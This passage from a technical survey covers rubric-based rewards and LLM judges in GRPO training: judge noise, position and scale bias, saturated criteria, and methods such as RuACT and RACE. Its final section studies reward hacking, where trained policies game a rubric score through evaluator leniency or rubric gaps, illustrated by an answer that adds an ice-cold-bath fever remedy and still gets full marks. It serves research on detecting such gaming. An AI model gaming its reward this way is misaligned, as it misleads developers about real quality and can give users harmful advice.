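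Using probabilities instead of sampled verdicts removes most of this noise. Suppose an evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7. A sampled verdict is 1 on 70% of readings and 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of about 0.46. Averaging four verdicts halves that to 0.23. The probability is 0.7 on every reading, which is the average of an unlimited number of sampled verdicts. A probe also avoids this sampling noise. But if the evaluator writes out its reasoning first, the probability depends on which reasoning it sampled, so some noise returns.

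### Wording and order

*JudgeSense* (2026) measures the effect of wording by giving the judge each of 880 items under two differently worded instructions for the same decision. It notes that some of the disagreement would occur even with identical instructions, so a test of wording also needs a comparison test that repeats the same instruction.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compares scoring methods on the same model, GPT-4o mini, using an original rubric, a paraphrase, and a version with the criteria in reverse order. Results tended to vary more between versions for methods that put the rubric straight into the prompt than for RULERS, the paper's own method. RULERS first turns the rubric into a fixed scoring specification, then adjusts the scores to match the distribution of human scores. According to *Autorubric*, this adjustment needs more than 200 labelled examples for each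 dataset.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the text of a criterion alone predicts the judge's verdict better than chance. This does not by itself establish a wording problem, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, so the text would help predict even a perfect judge's verdicts.

Clarifying a rubric doesn't necessarily make judges agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* reviews research suggesting that some edits tend to help, such as adding concrete examples or context and using a separate call for each criterion. More complex rubrics reduced agreement.

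The order of the score options matters because an evaluator that picks from a list is answering a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 9 to 120 billion parameters. They put each score from 1 to 5 in every position equally often, so an unbiased evaluator would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, was less biased, choosing the last position 23.7% of the time and the first 20.9%. Across the study, changing the order changed which candidate response scored best on 15% to 41% of prompts.

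*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends listing scores from highest to lowest, but the opposite biases of Gemma and GPT-OSS suggest that no single order suits every evaluator. Averaging scores across different orders works better. For GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval, averaging ten readings with rotated orders gave a correlation with human ratings 0.083 higher than averaging ten with one fixed order. Qwen3.5-9B gained 0.050 on the same summaries but nothing measurable on a set of stories. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, and for evaluators that benefited, three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

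Xu and colleagues found that when a prompt lists several criteria, their order also affects the scores. Scoring each criterion in a separate call avoids this.

An evaluator that compares two responses can favour one because it comes first or second. Xu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shi and colleagues, who found that this bias depends heavily on the difference in quality between the responses, not on the difference in length. Pairs that are close in quality are probably the most vulnerable, which would make the bias a particular problem in GRPO, where all the responses come from the same policy. The standard remedy is to judge each pair twice with the order swapped. Scoring each response alone avoids the problem.

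### Scale and output format

A judge can give the same response a different score when the scale is reversed, even though a 5 where 5 means "excellent" is the same judgement as a 1 where 1 means "excellent". In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues scored responses on both scales and converted the reversed scores back. They then compared how often a judge's scores matched across the two scales with how often they matched when it repeated the task on the same scale. Agreement was lower across scales in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. On SummEval, GPT-4o mini matched itself 90.1% of the time on the same scale but only 65.2% across scales. The figures were 97.7% and 80.8% for Gemma-4-31B, and 80.6% and 77.9% for Qwen3.5-27B.

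Converting the reversed scores and averaging them with the scores from the other scale made the results depend less on the scale's direction, without reducing agreement with people. This requires one extra reading per response.

Models repeat their exact scores less often on scales with more levels. In the same study, GPT-5 mini repeated its score 80.8% of the time on a benchmark with a five-point scale and 64.4% of the time on one with a ten-point scale, compared with 97.2% on yes/no criteria in *Rubricon*. The tasks and settings differ, and the comparison exaggerates the advantage of binary criteria because exact agreement counts an 8 followed by a 7 as a complete mismatch. Binary criteria also don't remove order effects. Most of the models Xu and colleagues tested had a stronger position bias with two options than with three or five.

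If a quality comes in degrees, describing each level helps fix its meaning. Shan and Shao see described levels as a middle ground between checklists, which are easy to add up but coarse, and written critiques, which are hard to turn into numbers. *Autorubric* advises describing things a reader can observe. "Cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" leaves less room for interpretation than "demonstrates excellent research".

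### A changed evaluator

Replacing the evaluator can change scores by more than training does. Tkachenko and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical prompts, one with their own rubrics and one with rubrics from a competing method called RRD. Three evaluators then scored the same saved responses against physicians' criteria:

| Evaluator | RRD policy | Rubricon policy | Difference |
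|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.648 | 0.675 | 0.027 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.035 |

Switching from Gemini to Claude lowers both scores by about 0.17, more than five times the difference between the policies. But all three evaluators favour the same policy by a similar amount. GRPO cancels a uniform shift like this as long as the same evaluator scores the whole group. However, switching partway through a run would cause a sudden drop in the reward curve.

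A new version of the same model can also change the ranking. On ResearcherBench, a test of research agents, Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave OpenAI's system 0.703 and Google's 0.693. When *Autorubric* repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's score fell to 0.620 and Google's stayed at 0.692. The scoring procedure also changed, so the new version may not explain the whole difference.

### What noise does in training

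Noise matters less for a benchmark average than for training with GRPO, which uses each response's own score. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 examples from each task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for its average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, because high and low errors mostly cancel over many examples.

Suppose one response deserves 0.7 and another deserves 0.5, and the evaluator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each score. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability that the worse response gets the higher score is

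$$P(\text{reversed}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the true difference, $\sigma$ is the noise, $n$ is the number of independent readings averaged for each response, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one reading, the order is wrong about 32% of the time. With four, it is wrong about 17% of the time. Bringing this below 5% takes 13 readings of every response, which would be expensive even with a small evaluator.

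A stable evaluator has much less noise than this. GPT-5 mini's runs disagreed on about 2.8% of criteria. If those disagreements are independent, its total score on a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria has noise of about 0.04. Noise of that size would almost never reverse the order of two responses whose true scores differ by 0.2, but it would do so about 17% of the time if they differ by 0.05.

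When the responses in a group are equally good, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise in their scores, and averaging more scores per response doesn't help. Suppose four responses all deserve 0.7, but the evaluator gives them 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If averaging brings the scores to 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the differences and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. These random errors partly cancel over many groups, but they make each update less accurate.

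In their training runs, Tkachenko and colleagues subtracted the group's average but didn't divide by its standard deviation. The advantages in this example would then be 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, and averaging would make them smaller. They don't report a comparison with the usual formula, and in one of the GDPO experiments described earlier, a policy trained without the division never formatted its answers correctly. Another option is to skip groups whose rewards vary no more than expected from the evaluator's noise.

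### Errors that averaging can't remove

Averaging repeated readings reduces only the errors that vary between them. Consistent errors remain, and a policy can learn to exploit them. *Autorubric* tested repeated readings on CHARM-100, a set of synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria. Llama-3.1-8B matched the reference labels on 19.4% of decisions. Combining three or five readings raised agreement by 2 to 5 points, but kappa stayed close to zero, meaning the verdicts were hardly better than chance. The same method made GPT-5.4-nano 2 to 4 points less accurate. These results come from single runs, so small differences may be noise.

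In a separate test on the same conversations, Gemini-3-Flash recognised only 14% of the responses labelled as too long. Asking it again in the same way would probably produce many of the same mistakes. Shuffling the options between readings reduces position bias. A second model might catch errors the first one misses, but a panel of Gemini and the two weaker models matched the labels less often (57.1%) than Gemini alone (60.4%).

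Developers can correct some consistent errors by collecting human scores for a sample of responses and fitting a rule that converts the evaluator's scores to the human scale. This calibration could remove most of the 23 points by which Llama-3-8B overrated the responses in Tiwari's study. But it can't improve the ranking if it keeps the total scores in the same order, and a constant excess doesn't affect GRPO anyway. Calibration matters more when the reward has a cut-off, such as a minimum score for accuracy.

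Putting human-labelled examples in the prompt can change the verdicts. *Autorubric* tested this with Gemini-3-Flash on 819 verdicts about students' chemistry answers. Adding five examples raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 others wrong.

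## Why do rubric scores often fail to separate better responses from worse ones?

An evaluator can give repeatable scores that are useless for training. If every answer to the fever question gets a 4, the scores give GRPO no way to favour the better answers. Scores may fail to separate responses because they cluster at one or two points of the scale, or because the evaluator's overall impression of a response affects its scores on several dimensions. They may also fail because all or none of the responses meet a criterion, or because the rubric is too coarse to separate the best ones.

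### Scores bunched together

In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a language-model judge rated teaching materials from several AI systems. On some criteria, such as inclusivity, every system scored near the maximum, and the largest gap between systems was less than 7% of the scale. In their written comments, expert teachers described clear differences in creativity and usefulness, but their numerical ratings were also inconclusive. The problem was therefore probably as much in the rubric as in the judge.

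Separating responses is harder when they are similar in quality, as they usually are within a GRPO group. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that among ten leading models, differences between the models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in judges' scores on three of four benchmarks. On a 0–5 scale, differences between systems had to exceed 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, to be distinguishable from noise, while the median improvement in published work was 0.28. The paper attributes the problem to scoring each response alone against a rubric, not to language-model judges in general.

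Changing the scoring scale may help separate better responses from worse ones. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the choice of scale affected how reliably scores measured quality, while more detailed instructions mainly made scores less sensitive to the prompt's wording. No tested model was acceptably consistent on every criterion.

### One impression behind several scores

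An answer's confident tone may lead an evaluator to also give it higher marks for accuracy and completeness. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Edward Thorndike described it in human ratings in 1920. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch had their text-writing judges mark each criterion separately in the main runs.

Scores on different dimensions can correlate because of a halo effect or because good writers tend to be good at several things. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to separate the two explanations using exam essays. The judges' scores on different dimensions correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, and the pooled human scores on one set of essays correlated at 0.64. After the researchers accounted for each essay's overall quality, the judges' average correlation fell to 0.264 (range 0.15 to 0.49).

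The study found no credible evidence that models are worse than trained people in this respect. But correlations for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one statistical calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another, so the researchers consider the question unresolved.

A halo effect makes extra dimensions less useful. Suppose an evaluator scores $K$ equally weighted dimensions with errors of the same size, and any two errors have a correlation of $r$. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

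$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)r}$$

independent scores. If the remaining correlation of 0.264 is all error, five dimensions are worth about 2.4 independent ones. At 0.49, they are worth 1.7. Separate calls for each dimension may not remove the halo effect, because the evaluator still reads the whole response each time and can form the same impression.

Checklists have a similar problem when criteria overlap, because a response can get credit twice for much the same thing. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* that 16% to 28% of the rubrics one model wrote contained two criteria where meeting one largely implied meeting the other.

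### Criteria with the same mark for every response

A saturated criterion is one that every response in the group meets, and an unreachable criterion is one that none of them meets. Neither affects the GRPO advantages, whatever its weight. To see why, recall that the reward is a weighted sum,

$$R_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k g_{ik},$$

where $g_{ik}$ is response $i$'s mark on criterion $k$ and $Z$ is the total weight. If criterion $j$ has the same mark for every response, subtracting the group's average removes it:

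$$R_i - \bar{R} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k \neq j} w_k (g_{ik} - \bar{g}_k).$$

The weight $w_j$ now appears only in $Z$. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, which contains the same factor $1/Z$, so $Z$ also cancels.

In the fever example, suppose four responses differ only in whether they explain the dose (+3) and advise fluids (+2). Naming the warning signs is worth +5, and either all of them do it or none do:

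| Response | Explains the dose | Advises fluids | Reward if all name the signs | Reward if none do | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| B | met | not met | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| C | not met | met | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.28 |
| D | not met | not met | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.39 |

The policy gets the same update whether every answer names the warning signs or none does. Raising that criterion's weight from 5 to 50 doesn't change the update unless the software skips the division by the standard deviation. In that case, the higher weight increases $Z$, which shrinks the effect of the criteria that do vary.

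*RuACT* (2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the medical prompts from Gunjal and colleagues, with eight responses per prompt and Qwen3-32B as the evaluator. Over 200 steps, they recorded 122,768 observations, each covering one criterion in one group. The criterion was unreachable in 25.19% of observations and saturated in 35.69%. Three-quarters of the groups contained both kinds. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* used other policies, with GPT-5.5 as the evaluator, and found that all responses in a group received the same mark on 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria.

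Most of the training was not necessarily wasted despite these figures, because responses in a group can still receive different total rewards when several criteria are inactive, as in the fever example. But the policy learns nothing directly from those criteria, and an unreachable one may be the most important in the rubric.

### Teaching what no response does

RuACT found that unreachable and saturated criteria need different remedies. When a criterion is unreachable, no response in the group shows the right behaviour, so training has nothing to reinforce. Drawing 64 more samples from the untrained policy produced a response that met the criterion for only 21% of the initially unreachable criteria.

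On 100 unreachable cases, naming the criterion in the prompt raised the share of responses that met it from 1.13% to 91.25%, while generic instructions raised it only to 3.38%. The researchers conclude that the policy can produce the behaviour but seldom does so unprompted.

That conclusion is probably too strong for some criteria, because their wording can reveal the answer. One question in the dataset asks how a patient's disease is inherited, and one of its criteria requires the response to identify the pattern as X-linked recessive. A model that is shown this criterion can copy the answer even if it could not produce it unaided.

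RuACT uses the named criteria to teach the policy. It adds as many as three unreachable criteria to the prompt and has a frozen copy of the policy write one response. If that response earns a higher total reward than all eight ordinary ones, the copy, with the criteria still in its prompt, assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in the best ordinary response. Training then moves the policy's probabilities towards the copy's. The policy is given only the original prompt, so it has to learn the behaviour without being given the criteria.

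The check on the total reward matters because a response can meet the named criteria but get worse in other ways. Only 44.86% of the guided responses passed the check. A version of RuACT that used only the teaching step scored 38.57% on HealthBench with the check and 37.45% without it.

### Splitting what every response does

When a criterion is saturated, the policy's responses already meet it, but some may meet it better than others. An independent judge scored the responses from 0 to 1 on each criterion and found differences in quality for 71% of the saturated criteria, compared with 29% of the unreachable ones.

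RuACT therefore splits saturated criteria into finer ones. If every answer names the warning signs, a finer criterion might require an explanation of what trouble breathing looks like in a small child. Another model proposes the finer criteria from the prompt and the original criterion, without reading the responses. The system keeps up to three that some responses meet and others don't, and gives them half of the original criterion's weight. Useful criteria were hard to find, because 64.10% of the 93,523 proposed had the same mark for all eight responses.

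These are the scores, in percent, from an evaluator that took no part in training:

| Policy | Medical test set | HealthBench | Science test set | ResearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 38.57 | 23.18 | 52.56 | 50.51 | 41.21 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 43.26 | 26.45 | 55.67 | 54.79 | 45.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RuACT | 43.35 | 27.83 | 58.83 | 58.65 | 47.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 50.38 | 35.45 | 66.16 | 59.16 | 52.79 |
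| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 53.55 | 37.62 | 70.08 | 64.82 | 56.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, RuACT | 56.34 | 40.12 | 70.59 | 69.44 | 59.12 |

RuACT's average was 2.1 points higher than GRPO's for the smaller policy and 2.6 points higher for the larger one. The gains were almost the same with a second judge. However, the researchers used one random seed, and RuACT takes more computing time than GRPO. RuACT's policy also wrote longer responses, which have more chances to meet a criterion.

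A much simpler method, which keeps the original rubric but discards groups of responses whose total rewards are all equal, did nearly as well as RuACT on the two medical tests. Qwen3-4B averaged 45.59% with GRPO, 47.78% with this method and 48.23% with RuACT. A developer could reasonably try the simpler method before building a system to rewrite criteria.

Ordinary training also makes some unreachable criteria reachable, perhaps because a policy that improves on related criteria starts to meet them too. Of 931 criteria that were unreachable at the start, 35.02% were met by at least one of eight responses after 200 steps of GRPO, compared with 42.86% after RuACT.

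Rubric criteria can be too narrow. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that the usual advice to make each criterion test one thing weakens the reward if followed literally. For example, separate criteria for "mentions the child's weight" and "mentions a dose" could give full credit to an answer that never connects the two. The paper recommends that each criterion test the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

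### Rubrics too coarse for the best responses

As a policy improves, more of its responses meet the rubric's basic requirements, and the evaluator increasingly has to choose between good answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes in this choice matter most. Their argument starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. The best policy under that penalty is

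$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, $\pi_r(y \mid x)$ is its probability after training, and $r$ is the proxy reward. A smaller $\beta$ lets training change the policy more. Because the reward is in an exponent, high-scoring responses gain far more probability than average-scoring ones.

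Suppose the original responses have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, the top tenth makes up 63% of the policy's output and the bottom half only 0.7%, so mistakes in scoring the bottom half hardly matter.

The effect on quality is easy to calculate if true quality also runs evenly from 0 to 1, so that the original policy averages 0.5:

| Evaluator | Average true quality, β = 0.1 | Average true quality, β = 0.01 |
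|---|---|---|
| Ranks every response correctly | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reverses the order of the worse half | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reverses the order of the better half | 0.60 | 0.51 |

If the evaluator ranks the better half of responses in reverse order, stronger training brings the policy almost back to where it started, because the responses it scores highest are only average in quality. A coarse rubric is more likely to produce ties than a reversed order. If it gives the whole better half the same score, the trained policy's average quality can be no higher than 0.75.

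This idealised model assumes that the proxy reward depends only on true quality, whereas real evaluators also respond to length, tone and other irrelevant features. But it explains why an evaluator can be accurate on a mixed test set and still train a poor policy.

Zhang and colleagues compared strong responses with one another to make rubrics more precise at telling them apart. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone. The system used that rubric to score a pool of responses from other models and picked the top two. GPT-4.1 then looked for differences between the two and added or revised criteria to capture them. The process could repeat with the new rubric. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that only one of them met, which concerned urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

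The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on several versions of the rubrics, with GPT-4.1 mini as the evaluator. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most diverse pool held 16 responses per prompt from a range of strong models. The accuracy columns show how often the rubric picked the response that GPT-4.1 preferred, and the win rates are against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

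| Responses used to refine the rubric | Accuracy, stronger responses | Accuracy, weaker responses | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
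| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

The accuracy figures count ties as wrong, so they can be below 50%. Refinement helped most on the stronger responses, as the theory predicts. The results don't match the theory perfectly, though, because the diverse pairs produced the best policy despite slightly lower accuracy on those responses.

In health, training the policy to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave a win rate of 25.8%, higher than reinforcement learning with the unrefined rubrics. Reinforcement learning did better than imitation when the rubrics were refined with great pairs, but not when they were refined with one good pair. In longer runs, policies trained with the unrefined rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then quickly got worse. Repeated refinement with diverse responses delayed this decline but didn't prevent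 it.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won. The researchers used the same model for both so that differing preferences between rubric writer and judge couldn't affect the result, but this means the win rates measure success by GPT-4.1's standards. The HealthBench gain is better evidence of real improvement because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria.

### Giving more weight to informative criteria

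A developer can also keep the rubric and change how much each criterion counts. If a share $p$ of the responses in a group meets a criterion, the variance of the marks for that criterion is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the responses meet it and zero when all or none do. Zhang and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics include a similar rule of thumb, that a model should fail about half the criteria.

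POW3R, a 2026 method by Tyagi and colleagues, adjusts the rubric's weights according to how much the marks differ within the group. *RuACT* tested a simplified version, which multiplies each weight by

$$1 + 2p(1-p).$$

A criterion that half the responses in a group meet gets 1.5 times its usual weight, and one that a single response in eight meets gets 1.22 times. A criterion that all or none of the responses meet keeps its original weight. The multiplier can't restore a criterion that no longer affects the advantages. The gains were small: the average rose from 56.52% with GRPO to 57.28% for Qwen3-4B, and from 45.04% to 45.27% for Qwen3-1.7B.

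A weakness of reweighting is that it assumes different marks reflect real differences between responses. If a criterion is so vague that the evaluator guesses, about half the responses in the group will pass by chance, and reweighting will boost that criterion the most.

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, changed the reward formula instead. They combined the marks on individual criteria into a continuous reward that preserves partial credit, and one version also adjusts for the number of criteria. They left out prompts with very few criteria because these gave little to learn from. On 500 heart-related questions from HealthBench, the adjusted version raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 0.362 to 0.502, close to the 0.508 of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. A clinician rated 61% of the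 responses acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. But the training also included a round of imitation learning before GRPO, so the comparison with the original model doesn't show how much the reward formula contributed.

### Estimating quality with item response theory

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* treats the criteria like questions in an exam, and each response has an unknown quality $z$. The probability that a response meets criterion $j$ is

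$$P(g_j = 1) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big).$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality $z$ at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the response's marks, under the prior assumption that $z$ is normally distributed around zero.

The exam model can separate responses with equal totals. Suppose a rubric has two criteria with equal weights, each with a difficulty of 0. "Explains the dose" has a discrimination of 1.5, and "ends on a reassuring note" has a discrimination of 0.5. If one response meets only the dose criterion and another meets only the reassurance criterion, a weighted sum gives both 0.5. If the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1, the exam model gives them rewards of about 0.32 and −0.32, because explaining the dose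 is better evidence of a good answer.

A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and the system updates the network with new marks during training. Saturated and unreachable criteria can also affect the advantages here, because the reward isn't a simple sum and each such criterion changes the estimated quality of different responses by different amounts. The system still can't separate two responses that get the same marks on every criterion.

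With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, these were the average shares of available points on four test sets:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the weighted sum | 73.8% |
| DIVA, which weights criteria by the variance of their scores | 73.1% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
| Item response theory | 75.5% |

DIVA's result shows that weighting by variance doesn't always help. Each figure comes from one training run, so differences of a point may not be reliable. The exam model did best on harder criteria, gaining 2.8 to 5.6 points over GRPO in most difficulty bands on two of the test sets. Its responses were shorter than GRPO's, so it didn't meet more criteria simply by writing more. On other benchmarks, the gains were only 0.1 to 0.7 points.

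The method can also reduce evaluator calls by using only the criteria likely to be most informative about the current group. With half the criteria, its average share of criteria met was within 0.1 points of that of ordinary GRPO with all of them.

Its main drawback is that it ignores the developer's weights when it calculates the reward. It assumes that every criterion measures the same underlying quality, but a criterion for a rare safety mistake may not. If otherwise excellent answers sometimes recommend aspirin, the method will treat avoiding aspirin as weak evidence of quality, even though the developer gave it a large weight. A separate minimum requirement would be safer for such criteria.

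### How rewards saturate during training

A criterion that separates responses early in training may stop doing so once the policy learns to meet it. Chen and colleagues studied this with Qwen3-8B as both the policy and the rubric generator. The evaluator, a frozen Qwen3-1.7B, read the rubric and then gave each response one overall score.

They first tried alternating between training the policy and training the rubric writer on a fixed schedule. At intervals, they checked 100 prompts and counted the groups in which every response had the same reward:

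| Training step | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with identical rewards | 32% | 27% | 27% | 29% | 44% |

The rubrics were still changing, so this isn't a pure test of a fixed rubric. The last figure comes from only 100 prompts and could be off by about 10 points. Faulty rubrics may have contributed to the rise, since the share of rubrics with valid formatting fell from 95% to 82% over the last 200 steps. Still, updating the rubric writer on a schedule didn't keep the rewards informative.

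The RACE method updates the rubric writer when rewards stop varying. If a group of responses receives nearly equal rewards, RACE checks whether the responses are nearly the same. If they are, it skips the group. Otherwise, it treats the rubric as the problem and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Once enough groups have high, nearly equal rewards, training switches to the rubric writer, which is rewarded for rubrics that widen the score gap between the saved responses.

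Under RACE, 24.5% of groups still had identical rewards, but the share didn't rise over time. In 95.5% of those groups, every response scored at least 0.8, so the usual problem was a rubric that all the responses passed, as with the 8B probe described earlier. The average standard deviation within groups also shrank from 0.073 to 0.064, making the remaining differences harder to tell from noise.

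After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule. Many of these benchmarks have answer keys, so the gain doesn't depend on a rubric judge's scores. However, the researchers took the comparison scores from earlier reports instead of rerunning those methods.

### When more spread doesn't help

RACE assumes that the response with the higher old score is better. If the old rubric ranked the two responses in the wrong order, the rubric writer is rewarded for increasing the worse response's lead. Adding random numbers to the scores can also spread them out, but the policy will then learn from differences unrelated to quality.

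The RuACT researchers tested this directly. They counted how many pairs of responses had different rewards, and how often the reward agreed with an independent judge about which was better, with half credit for ties:

| Criteria used for the reward | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.92% | 57.74% |
| Original and finer | 88.85% | 60.77% |
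| Original and finer, shuffled so that they no longer match | 90.44% | 53.62% |

The mismatched criteria separated the most pairs but agreed least with the judge. Even the properly matched criteria reached only 60.77% agreement, compared with 50% for random guessing. They removed about two-thirds of the ties, but the judge often disagreed with the resulting order.

A reward model that separates responses well on a fixed test can still train a worse policy. Chen and colleagues compared their method, RACE, with Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model that gives one overall score without a rubric. On RewardBench2, a test of picking the best response, Skywork scored 86.4%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator with RACE's rubrics scored 49.2%. But the policy trained with Skywork averaged 63.5 on the eight benchmarks, 9.5 points below RACE's and the lowest of all the methods they compared.

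## How do trained models game a rubric reward?

A reward that ranks responses well before training can mislead during training, because the policy writes more and more of whatever scores highly. Some of this is better answers, and the rest is text that scores well for some other reason, such as a vague sentence that the evaluator accepts as an explanation. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because GRPO makes a response more likely if it scored above its group's average, whatever the reason for the score.

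### Over-optimisation

Researchers measured reward gaming in ordinary reward models before rubric rewards became common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, so that it could check a measure of true quality constantly. The gold model labelled the training examples for a proxy reward model, and the policy then trained on the proxy's scores. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising, an effect called over-optimisation.

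For reinforcement learning, they described the gold score with a short formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $d$ measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, including its size and how much data it was trained on. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5 and falls back to zero when $d$ is 12.2, but a developer who watches only the proxy score sees no sign of the peak.

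*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The pattern also appears with rubrics, as in the longer runs by Zhang and colleagues, where policies peaked early and then got worse.

### The evaluator's mistakes and the rubric's gaps

A policy can raise its rubric score in two ways without improving, and the fever rubric can illustrate both. The first relies on a mistake by the evaluator. The rubric gives three points for explaining that the dose depends on the child's weight or age. Suppose a response tells the parent that "the right dose depends on several factors", and a lenient evaluator awards the points anyway. A better evaluator would correct this mistake.

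Now suppose a response names the warning signs, explains the dose, advises fluids, and adds that an ice-cold bath is the best treatment for a fever. The last claim is bad advice, but no criterion mentions baths, so even a perfect evaluator would give this response full marks. Here the fault is in the rubric, so replacing the evaluator wouldn't help.

A researcher can detect the evaluator's mistakes by having a stronger judge mark the same responses with the same rubric. To detect gaps in the rubric, the stronger judge has to compare the responses without it. Some studies address only one of these problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking by the difference between the training judge's marks and those of a stronger judge using the same criteria, so it wouldn't count the cold-bath response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*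 (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also studies the evaluator, by building known biases into the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured both in the same training runs, and theirs is the most detailed study of the problem so far.

### Training with a weak and a strong evaluator

They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric from RubricHub, a public collection. They trained for five passes through the data, with the policy writing 16 responses to each prompt.

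Each domain had two training runs, one with a weak evaluator and one with a strong evaluator, with all other settings the same. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the reference judge and never supplied the training reward. A criterion counted as met in the reference reward only if all three models agreed that it was met.

To choose the two evaluators, the researchers had several candidates mark the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each domain. They compared the marks with the panel's majority vote. These are percentages of all verdicts:

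| Evaluator | Agrees with panel, medicine | Agrees with panel, science | Wrongly "met", medicine | Wrongly "met", science | Wrongly "not met", medicine | Wrongly "not met", science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
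| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
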